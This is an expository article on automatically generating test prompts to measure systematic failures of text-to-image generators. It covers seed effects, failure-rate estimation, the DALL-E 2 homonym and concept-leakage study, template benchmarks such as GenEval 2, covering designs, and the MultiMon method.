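# Automatic generation of test prompts for finding systematic failures in image generators

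## Systematic failures of image generators and the limits of hand-written test prompts

An image generator is a model that draws an image from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are OpenAI's GPT Image models, used in ChatGPT, Google's Nano Banana models, Midjourney, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models. Their mistakes often follow a pattern. A generator might draw five cups when the prompt asks for four, give one object's colour to its neighbour, or draw both a baseball bat and the flying animal when the prompt mentions a single bat. To study such a pattern, researchers use test prompts, which are descriptions designed to check whether a generator makes a particular mistake. Early studies relied on small sets written by hand. With automatic generation, a program can write thousands of test prompts, enough to measure how often the mistake happens and on what kind of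 prompt.

The image generators of late 2026 are very good. Recent models score about 0.90 out of 1 on GenEval, an older automatic test of objects, colours and counts, though the best image model passed only 23.9% of the 801 deliberately hard prompts in *GenOlympiad* (2026), by Hu, Bell and Zheng. Even rare mistakes affect many images. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), its November 4 announcement of its newest image model, OpenAI says its image tools produce 4 billion images a week. At that volume, a mistake in one image out of ten thousand would come to 400,000 images a week.

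### How a prompt and a seed become an image

*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) describes the basic design that current generators share. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A second network, the backbone, uses these embeddings to produce the image, usually in a compressed form rather than directly in pixels.

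Image generators build pictures in different ways. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. Flow-matching models such as FLUX.2 also start from noise, but follow a straighter path to the picture that can take fewer steps. An autoregressive model such as Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 predicts a sequence of visual tokens, small coded pieces of the picture, one at a time, much as a chatbot predicts words. None of these designs has a built-in mechanism for counting, so producing "exactly four objects" depends on a learned mapping from numbers to pixels. Abdoli and colleagues say this is why counts, written text and matching colours to objects remain hard for every system they compared.

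Images from the same prompt vary because each starts from different random noise, which is set by a number called the seed. With the same model, settings, prompt and seed, a diffusion model will normally produce the same image again. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) switched seeds partway through generation in Stable Diffusion 2.0, an openly available generator, and found that the starting noise determined the content, while the noise added at later steps had no visible effect. The study also ran 22,512 prompts on two models with 1,024 seeds each, producing about 46 million images, and found that a given seed affected the images in similar ways across prompts. Some seeds repeatedly produced grey images. An object's position and size in the frame depended largely on the seed, whatever adjectives the prompt used to describe the object.

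These marks affect whether the picture is right. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds, using five seeds and 480 images per seed. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of images and the worst in 28.3%. The gap was wider for kinds of object they had not used before, at 38.3% against 17.5%. They attribute the gap to layout, saying that some seeds lead the model to spread objects out, for instance in a grid of four, while others crowd them into a small area where one or two go missing. A tester who uses one seed for the whole test therefore measures the generator and the seed together. The failure rate for "four" would be 59% with the best of these five seeds and 72% with the worst.

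In commercial products, the prompt can vary before the random seed has any effect. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the language model that calls the image tool automatically revises the user's prompt. Customers cannot switch off this rewriting in DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI generator, according to Microsoft's documentation, and the rewriting is random, so one original prompt may lead to many variants. If the rewriter turns "a bat" into "a fruit bat", the prompt no longer tests how the generator handles the ambiguous word. Both companies return the revised prompt to developers, so testers can check what the generator received.

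Sampling more seeds does not always give a tester more information. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) show in *It's Never Too Late* that two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, return surprisingly similar images when sampled repeatedly with the same prompt. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) links this problem to distilled models, which are trained to generate images in very few steps. Since twelve nearly identical images reveal little more than one, a tester working with such a model learns more by generating the same number of images from more prompts.

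### When a mistake is systematic

A systematic failure is a mistake that recurs across many prompts sharing a describable feature, such as "asks for more than three objects" or "contains a word with two meanings". One bad picture shows only that a mistake is possible, because another seed might have given a good one.

Li and colleagues found a systematic failure in counting. On their test prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced the right number of objects 75.0% of the time when the prompt asked for two, 43.3% for three, 29.2% for four, 23.3% for five and 16.7% for six. Accuracy fell as the requested number rose, and because each figure covers 30 kinds of object in 4 settings, a single kind of object or an unlucky seed cannot explain the drop.

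To put a rate on a failure, one has to say which prompts the rate describes. That whole set is the prompt population. It might be "all prompts of the form *number, object, place* with these 30 objects", or "everything people typed into ChatGPT's image tool last month", and the two would give very different answers. The failure rate is the share of images, over a stated prompt population, that show the failure. Suppose the population has N prompts that count equally, and prompt number i goes wrong in a share f_i of the images it could produce. Then the failure rate is

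F = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_N) / N.

Nobody can draw every possible image, so testers estimate F from a sample of prompts and a few images of each.

Generators with the same average failure rate can fail in quite different ways. Suppose one fails on every image for 10 prompts out of 100 and never on the other 90, while another fails on a tenth of the images for every prompt. F is 10% for both. A user of the second generator can simply run a failed prompt again, but rerunning never helps with the ten prompts on which the first generator always fails. A tester would like to find what it is about those ten prompts that causes the failures. It is therefore useful to look at several images per prompt and keep the per-prompt counts.

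Testing at scale has four stages. Testers first generate prompts from the population they care about. They then validate the prompts by checking that each one makes sense and that people would agree on what counts as a mistake. Next, they judge the images. Checking a hundred thousand images by hand would take too long, so they mostly leave this to a judge, a model or program that decides whether an image matches its prompt. Finally, they estimate the failure rate from the judgements. Errors from the earlier stages carry over into this estimate. For example, if the judge marks one correct image in twenty as wrong, a flawless generator will appear to fail 5% of the time.

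### The study of DALL-E 2 that posed the problem

*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022), a short paper from October 2022, carried out all four stages by hand. It tested whether DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had released that April, follows a basic rule of language, that each word in a sentence plays one role. A listener may take "a flying bat" to mean a wooden stick in the air or an animal in the air, but not both at once. In "a fish and a gold ingot", the word "gold" describes the ingot, so it cannot also describe the fish. Some linguists call this property resource sensitivity.

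Some phrases seem to be exceptions, such as "a gold fish and ingot", which can mean that both things are gold. But only certain sentence structures allow this reading, and linguists tend to explain it by assuming that the speaker left out a second "gold", which somewhat supports the rule.

The authors wrote prompts for three ways of breaking it. In homonym duplication, the generator draws two senses of one ambiguous word in the same image. These prompts needed careful wording because DALL-E 2 defaulted to one sense for nearly every word. Only "bass" and "date" produced both senses without context. For the other words, the authors usually added context that pointed to the neglected sense but still suited the default one. "Fan" alone produced the cooling device, but "a fan at a hot sports event" produced both a supporter and the device in all 12 images.

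The remaining prompts test for concept leakage, in which a word changes an object it does not describe. In some prompts, the word is a modifier. For example, "a fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish next to the ingot. In others, the word names one object and also alters another, as when "a seal is opening a letter" produced the animal and a letter with a wax seal.

Rassin and colleagues added control prompts for the leakage prompts, each changing a test prompt just enough to remove the suspected cause of the failure. They made 12 images for each prompt. The image counts below are sums of the per-prompt counts in their appendix, and the percentages are the ones they published.

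| What goes wrong | Example, with its control | Test prompts | Test images showing it | Control images showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word becomes two things | "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" (no control) | 17 | 164 of 204 (80.3%) | – |
| One modifier affects two things | "A fish and a gold ingot" / "A fish and an ingot" | 6 | 70 of 72 (97.2%) | 11 of 72 (15.2%) |
| One noun is a thing and also alters another | "A seal is opening a letter" / "A large water mammal is opening a letter" | 10 | 111 of 120 (92.5%) | 8 of 120 (6.6%) |

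The image count for the homonym row is slightly inconsistent. The paper's text gives 216 images, which would take 18 prompts, but its list has 17 prompts, which makes 204 images. No whole number of images out of 216 gives 80.3%, whereas 164 out of 204 is 80.39%, so it looks like 216 is an error and the percentage is correct.

Control prompts that leave out the suspected word help estimate how much of a failure that word causes. For "a ladybug and a person", where "lady" was suspected of leaking and making the person a woman, the generator drew a woman in 11 of 12 images. It also drew a woman in 6 of 12 images for "a bug and a person", about what one would expect if it drew men and women equally often, so "lady" accounts for perhaps five of the 11. Likewise, a basket appeared in every image for "a basketball near groceries", but also in 5 of the 12 images for "a football near groceries", because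 groceries often sit in baskets.

Some of the controls are weak. Their stated aim was to find out whether DALL-E 2 would draw the second object with the suspicious property regardless of the first. For "a zebra and a street", which tended to produce a striped pedestrian crossing, the control was "a zebra and a gravel street", which keeps the zebra and changes the street to a kind that rarely has a crossing. None of the 12 control images showed a crossing, but they don't show how often DALL-E 2 puts one on an ordinary street when the prompt doesn't mention a zebra. "A horse and a street" would have been a better comparison. At least four of the ten controls in this group keep the suspected word (those for zebra, squash, pool and leopard). Dropping all four barely changes the result, so the finding holds up. The other six pairs show the effect in 68 of 72 test images and 3 of 72 control images.

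Four more prompts left out the ambiguous word. "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" never mentions a crane, but all 12 images contained both the bird and the machine. None of the images for "a bird and a construction site" contained both. "A pinniped is opening a letter" produced a sealed letter in 7 of 12 images, though "pinniped" shares no spelling with "seal". The authors take this as a sign that the model maps words to concepts before drawing, so the confusion arises between meanings rather than spellings. This is a good suggestion, but four prompts are too few to establish it.

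They also mention that the second meaning rarely appears when the prompt specifies the intended one, as in "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium".

In their limitations section, Rassin and colleagues say that they wrote their prompts by hand to show the problems as clearly as possible, and did not measure the problems robustly. Doing so would require generating the same kinds of prompt automatically or semi-automatically, which they call "a challenging task".

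### What a hand-written set leaves unmeasured

The main problem is selection. The authors describe the 17 homonym prompts as ones that elicit the behaviour, and they do not report how many words they tried and dropped. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they tried 100 ambiguous words and that the 83 they dropped never produced a double image. The failure rate over all 100 words would be 164 out of 1,200 images, or 13.7%. With 1,000 words it would be 1.4%. The published 80.3% is compatible with either. It is a useful measure of how reliably a prompt that can trigger duplication does so on a new image, but it does not measure how often ambiguous words fail in general. A later study examined that question with far more words.

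This kind of selection is ordinary and legitimate research practice. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) describe it openly in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They looked for "default images", stock pictures that Midjourney returns for unrelated prompts when it does not recognise the words, such as a woman with a bird in place of a hat. They began with words of several meanings and with prompts like e-mail addresses, found that these gave too few default images, and moved on to prompts that gave more, such as invented names and corrupted words. This is a sensible way to find a phenomenon, but the resulting set of prompts will usually overstate how often it occurs.

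Small samples add to the problem, and the effective sample size is often smaller than the number of images. The 204 homonym images come from only 17 words, so the margin of error around the rate is wide. There are only six leakage pairs, so one unusual pair can shift the total. Removing the ladybug pair lowers the control rate from 15.2% to 8.3%.

Hand-written prompt sets are also limited by what their writers think of. A set written by three people contains only the ambiguities that occurred to them, and they were working in English, mostly with words for things that are easy to picture. The results will not reveal what they missed. Writers' habits can also affect how they select other people's prompts. When Simonen and colleagues moved from their own 130 prompts to hundreds of thousands of images made by Midjourney users, they threw out every prompt longer than 25 characters because all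 of their own had been shorter.

Rassin and colleagues tuned their prompts to DALL-E 2, and the same prompts may not measure the same thing on another model. In preliminary trials, DALL-E mini, a much smaller generator, drew only the common sense of each ambiguous word. Stable Diffusion showed the doubling less often, largely because it often failed to follow the prompt at all. Both would beat DALL-E 2 on a raw count of doublings. Rassin and colleagues reasonably suspect that these models did better because they were too weak to make this mistake, since a model that ignores half of the prompt has fewer chances to draw a word twice. Anyone comparing generators on one failure therefore also needs to know how often each one drew the requested scene.

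Hand-written test sets also go out of date. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of claims about machine understanding, tried DALL-E 2 informally at its release in April 2022. By October they found it "notably improved" under the same product name, with fewer mixed-up objects and fewer six-fingered hands. Its handling of the parts of objects had improved less. In November 2024 they reran their October 2022 experiments on object parts with DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, asking for instance for a rabbit with four ears or a violin without a bridge. They allowed three attempts and explained the mistake after each failure. DALL-E 3 got 2 of the 17 experiments right at once, 1 on the second attempt and 1 on the third, and failed the other 13 every time. Some failures therefore disappear within months while others last for years, and only rerunning the test shows which. New models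 now come out faster. OpenAI released Images 2.5, the model that Hu and colleagues tested, on September 8, 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026), and its successor followed eight weeks later.

Having more people write prompts can fix part of this. For *ImagenWorld* (2026), by Sani, Ku and colleagues, a team of annotators wrote about 3,600 tasks, a hundred for each combination of six task types and six topics, and people supplied 20,000 detailed annotations of the results from 14 models. That is enough to show broad patterns, such as that the models do well on art and photorealism and badly on screenshots and information graphics. But it is too little for narrow questions, because a hundred prompts spread over every sort of artwork will contain few ambiguous words, probably none with a control prompt.

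### Why people still write prompts by hand

The obvious alternative, looking at a random sample of outputs, can easily miss failures of the kind Rassin and colleagues studied because, as they point out in a footnote, most outputs look very good. If a failure occurs in one image out of a thousand, a random sample of 200 images has an 82% chance of containing no case of it. Someone who suspects the failure and writes a prompt for it may see it in the first dozen images. Rassin and colleagues also note that human language is full of rare cases. A failure that needs an unusual combination of words could therefore be predictable and still be missing from a large random sample.

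It is also easier to show that a failure exists than to measure its rate. All 12 images generated from the fan prompt were double images, which refutes the claim that DALL-E 2 gives each word one role. This refutation does not require defining a population of prompts. However, such a result cannot support a broad statement about what a system understands. Marcus and Davis draw large conclusions from their examples, but they themselves call it "doubly dangerous" to describe an AI system's errors in human terms on the basis of a few cases.

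Careful hand-written pairs of prompts can also isolate a cause, which a large volume of prompts alone cannot do. Across a million user prompts, pictures with zebras might often contain pedestrian crossings, but there would be several possible explanations, such as that people who ask for zebras in towns want a visual joke. Changing one word and keeping the rest of the sentence the same rules out most of them. To choose a good replacement, the writer has to know what else the original word contributes to the sentence. For example, "large water mammal" is a fair replacement for "seal" because it is still an animal that could plausibly hold a letter.

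Simonen and colleagues combined the two approaches. They made 520 images from their 130 hand-written prompts, sorted them by eye and found ten recurring default images. This sorting let them define default images as similar images from dissimilar prompts, a definition precise enough for a program to apply. They then used it to search 757,728 images from 189,432 user prompts and found clusters of default images there too.

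One group of the leakage prompts for DALL-E 2 also follows a reusable pattern. Rassin and colleagues describe it as two nouns and a modifier that makes sense with both nouns but grammatically belongs to the second. "A fish and a gold ingot" is one example, and a program with lists of nouns and modifiers could generate thousands more.

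## Building prompts from templates and word lists

The simplest automatic method turns a pattern like "a fish and a gold ingot" into a template, a sentence frame with empty slots. A program fills each slot with a word from a list, and each filled frame is a new test prompt. Because each word's slot is already known, the program can also write the questions for checking the image. For "a red car", it writes "Is there a car?" and "Is the car red?" without anyone having to interpret the sentence.

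### How GenEval 2 builds a prompt

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) has 800 prompts made this way to replace GenEval, which had become too easy for strong generators. Its template for two objects has seven slots: count, attribute, object, relation, count, attribute, object. Some prompts have only one object, and others extend the template to three. Only the object slots must be filled. An empty count slot becomes "a", and an empty relation slot becomes "and".

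| Slot | Words in the list | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 40 | 20 animals, such as "cat" and "flamingo", and 20 inanimate things, such as "chair" and "bagel" |
| Attribute | 18 | Colours, patterns and materials, such as "green", "striped" and "wooden" |
| Relation | 9 | Six positions, such as "behind", and the verbs "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over" |
| Count | 6 | "Two" to "seven" |

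The program combines these words at random, except that the three verbs can only join two animals. It can produce "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", but not a bagel chasing a flamingo. Kamath and colleagues wanted unusual scenes that didn't require the generator to turn an object into a character.

The size of a prompt is the number of atoms it contains. An atom is one checkable element: an object, attribute, count or relation. Suppose the program draws "five", "striped", "cat", "behind", "wooden" and "chair", and leaves the second count empty. The prompt is "five striped cats behind a wooden chair", which has six atoms, since "a" does not count as one. Each atom has one checking question: Are there cats? Are there five of them? Are they striped? Is there a chair? Is it wooden? Are the cats behind it?

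GenEval 2 has 100 prompts at each size from 3 to 10 atoms, a tiny sample of what the lists allow. The two-object frame alone can produce about 122 million prompts with every slot full and two different objects. That frame has room for only seven atoms, so every prompt with eight or more has three objects. A drop in scores between small and large prompts therefore reflects the extra objects as well as the extra details.

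### Why whole prompts fail more often than their parts

Kamath and colleagues had people check images from eight generators on half of the prompts and mark each atom the image showed correctly. A prompt passed only if all its atoms did. When no language model rewrote the prompts first, the best generator was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana), which got 84.4% of atoms right but only 31.0% of whole prompts.

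Simple arithmetic explains most of this gap. If each atom has the same chance p of being right, and getting one atom right makes no difference to the others, then a prompt with k atoms is entirely right with probability

p × p × … × p = p^k.

With p = 0.844, the formula gives about 0.60 for 3 atoms and 0.18 for 10. The next table compares the formula's values with the human scores for Gemini, which are based on 50 images at each size.

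| Atoms in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by 0.844^k | 60% | 51% | 43% | 36% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 18% |
| Entirely right, according to people | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |

The formula works well up to six atoms but predicts too many correct images beyond that. At ten atoms, it predicts about nine correct images out of 50, and two were correct.

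One of its assumptions is false, because some atoms are much harder than others. Gemini got 99.0% of objects and 91.4% of attributes right, but only about 70% of counts and positions. These differences don't explain the shortfall. A ten-atom prompt fills all but one of the slots for three objects. If the relations are positions, multiplying Gemini's scores for the ten atoms gives a pass rate of 14% to 18%, depending on which slot is empty. That is far above 4%, so atoms seem to become harder to draw when the prompt contains more of them.

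Mistakes can also cluster in the same images, which makes more whole prompts pass than the formula predicts. *EPIC* (2026) reports a test of a newer generator, FLUX.2-Klein-9B, on 240 of the GenEval 2 prompts with five seeds each. A judge model passed 79.5% of atoms and 35.7% of whole prompts, while the formula predicts about 26% for whole prompts. Some images probably had several mistakes while others had none, though the judge's errors may explain part of the gap. A correction method that ran the image models up to 32 times raised the share of whole prompts passed to 65.9%.

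Gemini's 31.0% also no longer reflects how well the best generators perform. Hu and colleagues found that on the harder prompts of GenOlympiad, the original Nano Banana passed only 5.5%, less than a quarter of the pass rate of its successor, Nano Banana Pro.

### ConceptMix and the cost of each added concept

In *ConceptMix*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already tested how generators perform as prompts grow. They replaced the fixed frame with a language model but kept the word lists, which held nearly a hundred concepts in eight categories: objects, colours, numbers, shapes, sizes, textures, styles and spatial relations. They left out actions because most objects cannot cut, dance or fly.

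To make a prompt, their program draws one object and k further concepts, so the image generator has k + 1 things to get right. Each further concept has a one in four chance of being another object. The program then attaches colours, sizes and the like to objects at random. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, selects which objects the spatial relations connect, and adds an object where the scene needs one for comparison, for example to show that something is tiny. Finally, it writes a description of the scene, rereads it, and rejects it if the scene is impossible. One prompt made with k = 5 is "A tiny elephant is positioned to the left of a tiny white broccoli".

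Descriptions written by GPT-4o read a little more naturally than filled templates, but the program has less control over what ends up in the test. GPT-4o rejected between 13% and 52% of the first drafts, mainly because of shapes (it rejected a triangular cat, for example). It rejected more as k grew, so large prompts contain fewer awkward shapes than the random draw would have produced. In about 1% of cases, the description differed slightly from the chosen concepts, as when GPT-4o put a piece of sushi in a man's hand.

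Wu and colleagues generated 300 prompts for each k from 1 to 7 and tested eight generators. DALL-E 3 did best throughout, but its share of entirely correct images fell from 83% at k = 1 to 50% at k = 3 and 8% at k = 7. The number of concepts explains only part of this drop, because DALL-E 3 also got fewer individual concepts right, 92% at k = 1 but 71% at k = 7. If the rate had stayed at 92%, all eight concepts at k = 7 would have been correct in 0.92^8, or 51%, of images. The 71% rate gives 0.71^8, or 6%, which is close to the measured 8%.

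Wu and colleagues conclude that each concept gets harder to draw as the prompt adds more. This is probably right, but the way they sample concepts exaggerates the effect. Every prompt contains one object plus k other concepts, so the guaranteed object makes up half of the concepts at k = 1 and an eighth at k = 7. A single ordinary object is usually easy to draw, so the larger prompts have a harder mix of concepts as well as more of them.

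They suggest training data is to blame. In a sample of captions from LAION, a large collection of images and captions used to train many generators, captions covered an average of 2.75 of the eight categories, and none covered more than six. Colours appeared in 476 of the 882 captions that mentioned an object, but shapes appeared in only 24 and spatial relations in 20. These counts fit the results, though they don't show that richer captions would fix the problem.

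### Running every prompt on the same seeds

Grimal, Le Borgne and colleagues, in *TIAM*, used a plainer template, "a photo of" followed by two objects, to study six versions of older diffusion models. If a template has N places for objects, each with an attribute, and no word appears twice, then a list of n objects and a list of m attributes give

n!/(n − N)! × m!/(m − N)!

different prompts. Five objects and six colours in a two-object frame give (5 × 4) × (6 × 5) = 600. Their main experiment had no colours and used every ordered pair from a list of 24 objects, which makes 24 × 23 = 552 prompts.

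Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the object correctly in 98% of images for one-object prompts, but drew both objects in only 41% for two-object prompts. The object named first appeared in 80% of images and the one named second in 60%. The 552 two-object prompts include each pair in both orders, such as "a car and a bear" and "a bear and a car". Each object therefore comes first as often as second, so the gap must come from the order and not from some objects being easier to draw. If the two objects appeared independently, both would appear in 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of images. The lower figure of 41% suggests that drawing one object makes it harder to draw the other.

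Grimal and colleagues also ran all 552 prompts on the same 64 seeds, so they could compare the seeds on identical prompts, with 552 images for each. In all six cases, some seeds did much better than others, as in Li and colleagues' counting test. The spread between seeds within one generator was much larger than the difference between the generators' averages. When Grimal and colleagues tried some of the best and worst seeds on objects outside their lists, the good seeds still gave better images, although they show only a few examples.

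Using the same random seeds for every prompt makes it easier to tell a difficult prompt from an unlucky seed. This takes no extra computation, but the tester needs enough seeds. Grimal and colleagues found that scores settled at about 16 images per prompt, and they used 32 in most experiments to be safe.

### Covering many combinations with few prompts

Every new slot multiplies the number of possible prompts. In an example from Grimal and colleagues, a template with five objects drawn from a list of 30 allows 17,100,720 prompts. Testers can use a random sample instead of the full set. In Grimal and colleagues' experiments, about 300 prompts were enough to reproduce the averages from the complete sets, which had 552 to 756 prompts.

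A random sample is good for estimating an average but can easily miss a particular combination. Software testers have long used covering designs for this problem. A pairwise covering design is a small set of tests in which every value of one slot meets every value of every other slot at least once. Take a template with three counts, three colours, two animals and two places. It allows 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 prompts, but nine are enough to cover all the pairs:

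| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | cats on a beach | dogs in a forest | cats in a forest |
| **Three** | dogs on a beach | cats on a beach | cats in a forest |
| **Four** | cats in a forest | cats on a beach | dogs on a beach |

The first cell stands for "two red cats on a beach". A smaller set would miss some pairs, because the counts and colours alone form nine. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a nine-test example with lists of the same sizes, and names standalone programs that build such designs, including ACTS and PICT.

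The nine prompts never include two red dogs, so this design will miss a failure that occurs only with that combination of three words. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that covering designs assume most failures need only a few factors to interact. A tester who doubts this can cover all three-way combinations instead, but that requires more prompts.

The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the prompt into slots, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. If "two red" were one value in a list of nine, and "cats on a beach" one value in a list of four, covering all pairs would take all 36 prompts.

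*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) used a three-way design at a realistic scale. Its method, PromptAttack, tests image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows, rather than image generators. It uses a generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, only to make the pictures.

The lists for pictures of people contained 3 ages, 3 genders, 10 regions, 9 hair types and 15 backgrounds, including "unspecified" where allowed. These values form 12,150 subgroups, such as old women with curly hair in a forest. A set of 1,371 subgroups was enough to include every combination of values from any three lists. This is close to the minimum, because the three longest lists form 10 × 9 × 15 = 1,350 combinations and each needs its own subgroup. A random sample of 1,371 subgroups would have missed about a third of those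 1,350 combinations. At 16 images per subgroup, testing only the chosen set reduced the number of images from 194,400 to 21,936.

In a second experiment, they covered 18,720 kinds of minivan picture by testing 1,230 of them, and found a failure that shows why covering pairs of factors may not be enough. In rear views, one classifier never mistook the minivan for a snowplough when the only change was to make it small, make it orange or put it in front of a forest. Snowy weather alone caused the mistake in 3% of images, and all four changes together caused it in 30% of 1,000 images. They found that at least three factors were needed to explain most of the variation in the snowplough errors.

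The same designs work for testing generators, where the goal is to find pictures that don't match their prompts. Metzen and colleagues, who were testing classifiers, had to keep such pictures from distorting their results, because a classifier is right not to detect a minivan in a picture without one.

A covering design also gives a poor estimate of the overall failure rate. Only three of the nine prompts in the table mention dogs, although half of the 36 possible prompts do. If a generator failed on every dog prompt and never on a cat prompt, the nine prompts would give a failure rate of 33% instead of 50%. A covering design is therefore useful for finding failures, but a random sample is better for measuring how common they are.

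### Where templates work well and what they miss

The main advantage of a template is that the tester knows exactly what each image should contain. Kamath and colleagues contrast their prompts with one that a language model wrote for an older benchmark. It begins "The rich, complex flavors of the aged wine tantalized the palate", and nobody could say which images would be wrong for it. Questions for checking the image also cover the whole prompt when they are built from the template's slots, whereas a language model writing questions about a long sentence may leave something out.

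Exact questions are also cheap to answer. Wu and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o could check all 16,800 of their images, asking up to eight questions about each, for about $74, while their human study of 350 images cost $660.

Templates also make fair comparisons easy, because the program can use every word equally often and in every position. They suit programs that search for failures step by step, such as *FailureAtlas* (2025), because changing one slot changes one thing about the scene. They also clearly define the prompt population as every prompt the template and word lists can produce.

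Few people would type most of those prompts, however, so a generator could do badly on metal flamingos and still serve its users well. The combinations are odd but possible to depict. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a set of reference images, one for each of the 800 GenEval 2 prompts, made by generating candidates and editing those that were partly right.

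The wording of the frame also matters. Grimal and colleagues asked for three objects with a comma ("a car, a bear and a chair") and with joining words instead ("a car next to a bear and a chair"). DeepFloyd IF, one of the generators they tested, drew all three in 12% of images with the comma and 21% with the joining words. Another generator did slightly better with the comma. A tester who uses only one frame can't tell how much of the failure rate comes from its wording, so repeating part of the test with a second frame is worthwhile.

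Templates also can't reveal failures that depend on words outside their lists. GenEval 2 has no bats, seals or cranes, so it would never have produced the double images that Rassin and colleagues found. The choice of words often depends on what the judge can assess. Grimal and colleagues chose objects that their detection program could recognise, and dropped orange and brown because both measured too close to other colours. Wu and colleagues left out the number six because generators already struggled with it on its own. These choices are reasonable, but they prevent the test from finding some failures.

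Even with the right words, questions about the filled slots can miss a mistake. Suppose the prompt is "a fish and a gold ingot", and the generator draws a golden fish next to a gold ingot. The image passes all three questions because it contains a fish and an ingot, and the ingot is gold. Catching the colour that leaked onto the fish also requires a question about the empty slot, such as "Is the fish gold?" The program can easily generate this question because it records which slots are empty, but the tester has to think of including it.

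Anyone who can generate test prompts from a public template can also generate training prompts. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes 50,000 training prompts made for GenEval 2 and kept separate from the official 800. This is a legitimate way to improve a generator, and the separation prevents it from simply memorising the test. But a generator trained this way may improve more on GenEval 2 than on the same requests in everyday language.

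## Having language models write the prompts

A template can only combine words from the tester's lists, but a language model can write prompts about things nobody thought to include, such as a frozen waterfall or a wilting pot plant. The drawback is that the tester knows less about what the test contains. Anyone can list the prompts that a template allows, whereas a machine-written set is a sample of whatever one language model tends to write in response to one instruction.

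A language model asked only for "difficult prompts" can draw on little besides what people have already written about image generators. Researchers therefore also give it pairs of sentences that a program has flagged as likely to cause failures, prompts that people wrote, or a specification of what each prompt must contain. In each case, the model writes its prompts before the generator produces any images. Methods that adapt to the generator's mistakes often start from prompt sets like these.

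### Generalising from mined examples

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes MultiMon, a program for finding failures that nobody has thought to look for. It exploits a weakness of image generators that use the text encoder CLIP, as most did at the time. If CLIP turns two sentences with different meanings into almost the same embedding, the generator will tend to draw the same picture for both, and unless that picture fits both sentences, it will be wrong for at least one.

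MultiMon starts with a large collection of sentences, either photo captions from the MS-COCO dataset or sentences from SNLI, a dataset for testing language understanding. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair twice, once with CLIP embeddings and once with embeddings from DistilRoBERTa, a text encoder that serves as the reference for meaning. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. MultiMon discards pairs that score above 0.7 on DistilRoBERTa, because they may just say the same thing in different words, and keeps the 150 remaining pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. None of these steps requires an image, which saves a lot of time, since some of the tested systems took over a minute per output.

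Next, MultiMon gives a language model the 150 pairs and prompts it to describe the kinds of differences CLIP seems to miss. From pairs like "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", GPT-4 can infer that CLIP barely distinguishes between words of quantity. GPT-4 then writes new pairs from a description of each pattern. It could write at most 41 at a time, so Tong and colleagues prompted it twice and got 82 new pairs per pattern. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. They chose this threshold because, when they looked at images, wrong pictures became noticeably more common at about that value.

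GPT-4 found 14 patterns in the two collections. The table shows six of them, each with one of the new pairs.

| Pattern | A new pair written by GPT-4 | New pairs above 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "A bowl with many apples" / "A bowl with few apples" | 98.7% |
| Time | "A couple getting married" / "A couple who are about to get married" | 96.2% |
| Who does what | "A man teaching a woman" / "A woman teaching a man" | 91.5% |
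| Position | "A cat sitting on top of a car" / "A cat sitting underneath a car" | 89.6% |
| Number | "A man juggling three balls" / "A man juggling five balls" | 72.0% |
| Action or state | "A waterfall flowing rapidly" / "A waterfall frozen in winter" | 41.5% |

The patterns found depended on which collection the sentences came from. Only the photo captions led to the pattern about time, and only SNLI led to the one about number. A tester who uses a single collection will therefore miss failures involving things its writers rarely mention.

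Tong and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 could identify these weaknesses without the mined pairs, since its training data might already have described them. Without the pairs, it named only two of the 14 patterns, homonyms and "subtle differences". When it wrote new pairs for those two patterns, 4.9% of the homonym pairs and 53.7% of the subtle-difference pairs passed the threshold.

High similarity in CLIP only suggests that a generator will fail, so the researchers also tested generated images. They took 100 pairs of prompts from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that worked the same way but started from random pairs of captions. They gave each pair to Midjourney 5.1 or one of three versions of Stable Diffusion. Two authors looked at each image next to both prompts, without knowing which method had produced the pair, and decided which prompt the image matched, if either. A pair failed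 if at least one of its two images seemed to match the wrong prompt or neither. MultiMon's pairs failed 80.0% of the time and the baseline's 20.5%.

These are failure rates for pairs of images, so the rate for single images could be much lower. If 80% of pairs contain at least one wrong image, between 40% and 80% of the images are wrong. For example, a generator that always draws a full bowl draws "many apples" correctly and "few apples" incorrectly, so it fails on every such pair but on only half of the images.

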